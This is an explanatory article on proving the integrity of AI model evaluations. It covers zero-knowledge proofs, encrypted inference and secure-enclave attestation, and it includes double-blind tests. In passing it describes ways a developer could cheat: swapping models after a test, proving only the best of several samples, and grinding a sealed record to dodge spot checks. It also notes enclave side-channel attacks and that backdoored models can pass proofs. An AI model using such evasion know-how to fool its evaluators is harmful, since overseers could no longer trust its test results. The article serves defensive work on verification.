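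On networks of three and four layers, the client did 8 to 80 times less work than if it had run the network itself. Producing the proof added less than 5% to the company's work, and a wrong answer had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

But the client needs the model's parameters to do its part of the check, so SafetyNets suits an owner who rents computing power, while a black-box tester can't use it.

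### Proving a calculation on hidden numbers

A zero-knowledge proof lets the tester make similar checks on numbers it never sees. The developer commits to its parameters, then proves that the network's equations give the reported answer when computed with those parameters.

The proof in *pvCNN* must convince users who weren't present during the test, so the developer generates its random challenge by hashing its own commitments. It can't predict the hash before committing to its numbers, so it can't choose them to suit the challenge. For the encrypted part of the calculation, Weng and colleagues put the chance that a wrong result passes this check at a negligible 4,096 in $2^{109}$.

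The proofs they use, zk-SNARKs, begin with a setup step that turns secret random numbers into public values. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers can produce convincing proofs of false statements, so a developer under suspicion must not run the setup alone.

### Calculating with encrypted pictures

Homomorphic encryption hides the test data from the developer while the model runs. In a toy version, a tester hides the numbers 5 and 7 by adding 100 and 200 to them, and sends 105 and 207. The developer adds these to get 312 without seeing the original numbers, and the tester subtracts 300 to get the correct sum, 12. Real schemes also allow multiplication, and whoever holds the key can decrypt the result without repeating the developer's computation.

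Like SecureDL, pvCNN has to replace the step that sets negative numbers to zero. In the encrypted part of the model, Weng and colleagues use $y^2 + y$ instead, which gives 6 for $y = 2$, where the usual operation gives 2. They also round the parameters to eight bits so that the proofs can handle them. The score therefore applies to the converted model, and a developer who sells the unconverted one is selling a slightly different model from the one it tested.

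By their estimate, full encryption would also make a calculation take 10,000 to 100,000 times as long, and proving the calculation correct would be impractical. They therefore encrypt only part of the run.

### A test from start to finish

1. Each tester commits to its pictures, encrypts them and uploads the encrypted copies.
2. The developer splits its model in two. It keeps the early layers private, sends the later layers to an outside server, and publishes a commitment to each part.
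3. The developer downloads the encrypted pictures, runs the early layers on them, and proves that it used the parameters it had committed to.
4. A re-encryption step converts the encrypted results so that the outside server can open them with its own key.
5. The server decrypts these intermediate results, runs the later layers on them in the ordinary way, and proves that it did so correctly. It compares the predicted labels with the true ones and sends the score to the platform.
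6. A group of independent computers combines the proofs for all the testers into one, checks it, and votes on whether it is valid.
7. A later user looks up the score and the outcome of the vote.

Combining the proofs saves work because they all concern the same model. In essence, the method multiplies the equation behind each proof by a different power of a random number and adds the results. If one equation is false, the sum will almost certainly be false too, so a single check covers every tester.

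| Evidence | Who produces it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the pictures | Testers | Scoring the model on other pictures |
| Commitments to the two parts of the model | Developer | Switching to another model during the test |
| Proof for the early layers | Developer | Inventing the intermediate results |
| Proof for the later layers | Outside server | Inventing the predictions |
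| Linking proofs | Developer and server | Feeding a layer anything but the previous layer's output |

The public statement that the server proves includes the predicted labels. If the true labels are public too, anyone can recalculate the score and see from the count whether a picture is missing.

The handover between the two parts needs particular care because the developer and the server may be colluding. The developer's proof ends with encrypted numbers, and the server's begins with decrypted ones. Weng and colleagues state that a further proof shows the two match, but the linking proof they write out in full instead joins two proofs about the first layer. Their security theorem also describes an attacker who doesn't know the parameters of the early layers, although the developer knows them. The underlying proof systems are supposed to withstand any prover, so the theorem may just be loosely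 worded.

### One multiplication instead of millions

The early layers of an image classifier consist mainly of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of parameters, called a filter, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies each parameter by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. A 5 × 5 filter has 576 possible positions on a picture of 28 × 28 pixels and needs 25 multiplications at each, or 14,400 in total. Applying five such filters to 1,000 pictures takes 72 million multiplications.

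In the older circuit form, each of those multiplications is a separate gate, and proving time grows with the number of gates. Weng and colleagues instead write copies of the filters, shifted to every position, into one large matrix $W$, and the pictures into another, $X$. The product $Y = WX$ contains the result of every convolution. Their circuit treats whole matrices as single values, so it needs only one multiplication gate.

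To check the product, the proof uses a random matrix $Z$ and tests whether

$$\sum_{i,j} Z_{ij}\,(WX)_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} Z_{ij}\,Y_{ij}.$$

Suppose the true product has the entries 19, 22, 43 and 50, and the developer reports the last one as 51. If the random entries of $Z$ are 2, 7, 1 and 3, the left side is 385 and the right side is 388. A single wrong entry goes undetected only if the matching entry of $Z$ is zero, and each entry of $Z$ can take around $2^{254}$ values.

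For 200 × 200 matrices of random whole numbers, the new form made proving 13.9 times faster and setup 17.6 times faster, and it shrank the setup file from 769 to 3.7 megabytes. The older form can't handle more than about 10 million multiplications, which limits it to matrices of about 215 × 215, while the new one worked up to 3,360 × 3,360, the size needed for the 1,000 pictures and five filters. A matrix of that size has 11.3 million entries, far fewer than 72 million multiplications, even though 70% of the picture matrix was zeros added to make it square.

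The encrypted part was slow even for LeNet-5, a very small classifier of handwritten digits. Running the first convolution on one encrypted picture took 13 seconds and used 5 megabytes of storage. Running the network through the third of its five main layers took 54 seconds and used 1.7 gigabytes. With the split just after that layer, 100 pictures took three and a half hours, so a test with 500 would take nearly 18 hours, not counting the time to produce a proof.

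Operations other than matrix products still need the older circuit form. For a 3,360 × 3,360 matrix, proving that the software had set the negative entries to zero took 24 minutes, after a 92-minute setup.

These timings are all for separate parts of the system. Weng and colleagues implemented the matrix proofs, the proofs for the other operations and the encrypted run, but published no timings for combining testers' proofs or for a complete test. They list the setup file for color pictures at more than 15 billion kilobytes, or 15 terabytes, compared with about one gigabyte for digits. This is probably a mistake in the units.

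### What the proofs leave open

A proof only establishes what the model did with the testers' pictures, so a poor or backdoored model can have a valid one.

The intermediate results can also reveal the pictures. The outside server sees these results unencrypted, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct an input from the output of a network's early layers. Splitting the model later leaks less but leaves more of the work under encryption, where it takes more computation. Weng and colleagues suggest training the model to resist reconstruction, and their privacy guarantee assumes a good split. If the server passed the intermediate results to the developer, reconstruction would be even easier, because the developer knows exactly what the early layers do.

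A user who only looks up the outcome of the vote has to trust the platform and a majority of the computers that voted. A more suspicious user could check the combined proof directly.

The design does not stop the developer from serving another model after the test. But the commitment to the tested model stays on the platform, so customers could also demand proof that their own answers came from that model. Whether a provider could practically supply these proofs depends on how much computation each one takes, and today's language models are vastly larger than LeNet-5.

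### Proofs for language models

Many researchers have measured their systems on GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has about 120 million parameters. In *ZKTorch* (2025), a proof for GPT-2 took 599 seconds, a sixth of the time that an older system, ZKML, needed on the same hardware. The proofs were at least three times smaller than those of *pvCNN*. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve, an open-source system, took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large version, with only 16 tokens of text.

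Graphics chips have made proofs feasible for much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, and that checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for Qwen2.5-32B, or about 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token.

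| System | Model | Main hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2 | Ordinary processor | 3,601 seconds |
| ZKTorch | GPT-2 | Ordinary processor | 599 seconds |
| DeepProve | Smallest GPT-2, 16 tokens | Ordinary processor | 104 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Ordinary processor | 21.8 seconds |
| zkLLM | GPT-2 | Graphics chip | 15.8 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | Graphics chip | 388 seconds |
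| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Graphics chip | 0.015–0.024 seconds per token |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the machines and the lengths of text differ. Per parameter and token, Sable was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM was on a 13-billion-parameter model, but Sable also ran on a considerably more powerful chip. At Sable's speed, a test of 500 questions with 1,000 tokens each would take 2 to 3.5 hours to prove, and an evaluator could easily wait that long.

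Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the parameters stay secret, and secrecy is the reason a developer would want a proof. zkLLM does hide the parameters, but it approximates some of the model's operations, whereas Sable reproduces every rounding step exactly. *Sable* also describes FlashProve, another 2026 system, which is zero-knowledge and proved a much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per token for each parameter used. At that speed, proving a 500-token answer from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 28 seconds.

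Long texts take more computation to prove, because language models repeatedly compare each token with the others, and doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the comparisons. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which deals with proofs of training, one step of these comparisons took 56–64% of the proving time for models of around a billion parameters. FlashProve's figure comes from texts of 1,024 tokens, where the comparisons are still a small part of the work.

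Proving only a random part of the calculation takes less computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider seals a record of the whole run, then proves only a sample of the model's layers. This extended the method to Llama-2-70B, though in a single run. As with spot-checking answers, the chance of catching a provider depends on how much it falsified. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, so proving eight of them would give only a 10% chance of catching a provider who had tampered with one layer. The main experiments also derived the sample from the sealed record alone, so a provider could prepare many slight variations of the record and keep one whose sample missed the falsified layers. Adding a random number from a public source would prevent this.

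The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further by checking only a path of individual neurons through the network. The provider commits to the whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, and the client checks the proof in 12.4 milliseconds. This is fast enough for ordinary customer requests, but the method gives a weaker guarantee than a proof of the whole run, and each proof reveals the parameters along the path.

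Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a dishonest developer can run the model several times on the same question and prove only the best answer. If a model is right 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts is right is 99%. The proof therefore has to cover the random choices too, and these must be generated from numbers the developer couldn't pick, such as ones the tester supplies after the developer has committed to the model.

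### Chips that sign for what they run

Secure hardware provides similar evidence with much less overhead. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. Attestation lets an outsider check what is running inside. Trask and colleagues describe roughly the following procedure.

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it.
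2. The tester sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with that number, using a private key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The tester checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the program it expects. Only then does it send any test data, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.

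The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement. The comparison in the last step requires knowing which program a hash belongs to, so the developer should publish the program's source code in a form that anyone can rebuild to get the same hash.

Cai and colleagues propose that the published program inside the enclave hash the model's parameters whenever it loads them. The hash doesn't reveal the parameters, but customers can check that a model's name always comes with the same hash. If the tester recorded the hash during the evaluation, customers could detect a later swap by comparing the two.

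Cai and colleagues served Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection. With 64 requests at a time, throughput fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9%. With one request, it fell from 117 to 99, or 15.4%. The 2.9% loss matters more to a busy commercial provider. The wait for the first token rose by 16% with 64 requests and 9% with one. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) found the added delay negligible for models as large as Qwen-32B.

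Much larger models now run in enclaves too. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an audit of GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, whose enclave service the auditors used. The enclave slows ordinary use of such a model by 5–7%, but the auditors also recorded the model's internal activity, which raised the overhead to 33–38%. The recording tool makes the main processor and the graphics chips exchange many more messages, and the hardware encrypts each one.

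The overhead is low, but the tester has to trust the chip maker. Ghodsi and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, since a client can't easily verify that a chip is tamper-proof. Trask and colleagues argue that a dishonest cloud company would need the manufacturer's help to cheat. That is reassuring if the two have little reason to collude and nobody finds a flaw in the chip.

### From the test to the customer's answer

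*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links a model's test to its later use. The developer loads the encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test and the code that marks it. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement with the result and the hashes of the model and the test. Later, customers send their questions to another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the published one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the question, the model and the test result.

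This would prevent every kind of cheating in the original threat model, including a swap after the test. But it protects only customers who use the attested service and check the signatures, so a provider could still run a different model for everyone else.

The prototype ran a four-bit quantized version of Llama-3.1-8B on CPUs. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as on the same CPUs without an enclave and about 48 times as much as on an unprotected GPU, which cost $0.12. Most of the gap between $5.80 and $0.12 comes from using CPUs, so the design should be far cheaper to run on newer GPUs that support enclaves.

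Schnabl and colleagues also let a developer test a quantized model and then serve the full one, with a signed statement that the quantized model was made from the full one. This helps when the full model is too large for the test enclave, but the score can be misleading. On a general knowledge exam, their quantized model scored 51.4% in the enclave, while the full model scored 58.9% on a GPU. A similar gap on a test of dangerous abilities would make the full model look safer than it is.

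### Tests where neither side sees the other's secrets

Enclaves can also keep a test secret from a developer that won't share its model's parameters. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced such a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined, whose software coordinated the tests, Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers, and the testers never saw the model's parameters.

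OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier rehearsal by the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that used no confidential data or models. The rehearsal used five rows of a public biology data set, and GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models.

Even if the model and the questions are encrypted, each side also brings code, which could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. But the code may itself be a trade secret, so Trask and colleagues propose that each side show its code with the sensitive parts blacked out. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. No function on the list can send data anywhere.

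The Gemini test fell short of this plan. Rewriting Google's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so the testers couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. Google therefore developed the model, operated the machine and helped verify that machine. The pilot is good evidence that a large company can run its model this way, but weaker evidence that the method would stop a company determined to cheat.

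Trask and colleagues didn't publish the model's scores or measure the slowdown. They found that legal agreements and code review were a greater obstacle than computation. Their procedure ends when the enclave releases the result, so it doesn't link the tested model to the one Google's customers use. The public service would also need an attested hash, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues.

Hospitals can now use a similar arrangement. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the medical testing platform MedPerf has begun to run in Google's enclaves, with both the patient data and the model's code hidden. Developers who refused to send hospitals a working copy of their model may find this easier to accept.

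### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways into enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds of attack:

- Side-channel attacks infer secrets from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes.
- Active attacks interfere with the enclave while it runs.
- Memory aliasing makes two different addresses lead to the same piece of memory, which can get around the chip's protections.

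A leak of the secrets built into the chips would be worse, because an attacker could then sign false statements about any program. Developers who run their own data centers are especially well placed to attack an enclave, since they have physical access to the machines for as long as they like.

The main defence against known flaws is to stop trusting the affected versions. The signed statement identifies the software and the version of the chip's built-in code, so a tester can reject anything older than the latest fix. This doesn't help against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

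Testers can also repeat the evaluation on chips from different manufacturers, so that forging a result would require breaking more than one design. But each extra chip also receives the model and the test, and Schnabl and colleagues point out that a flaw in any one design would be enough to leak both.
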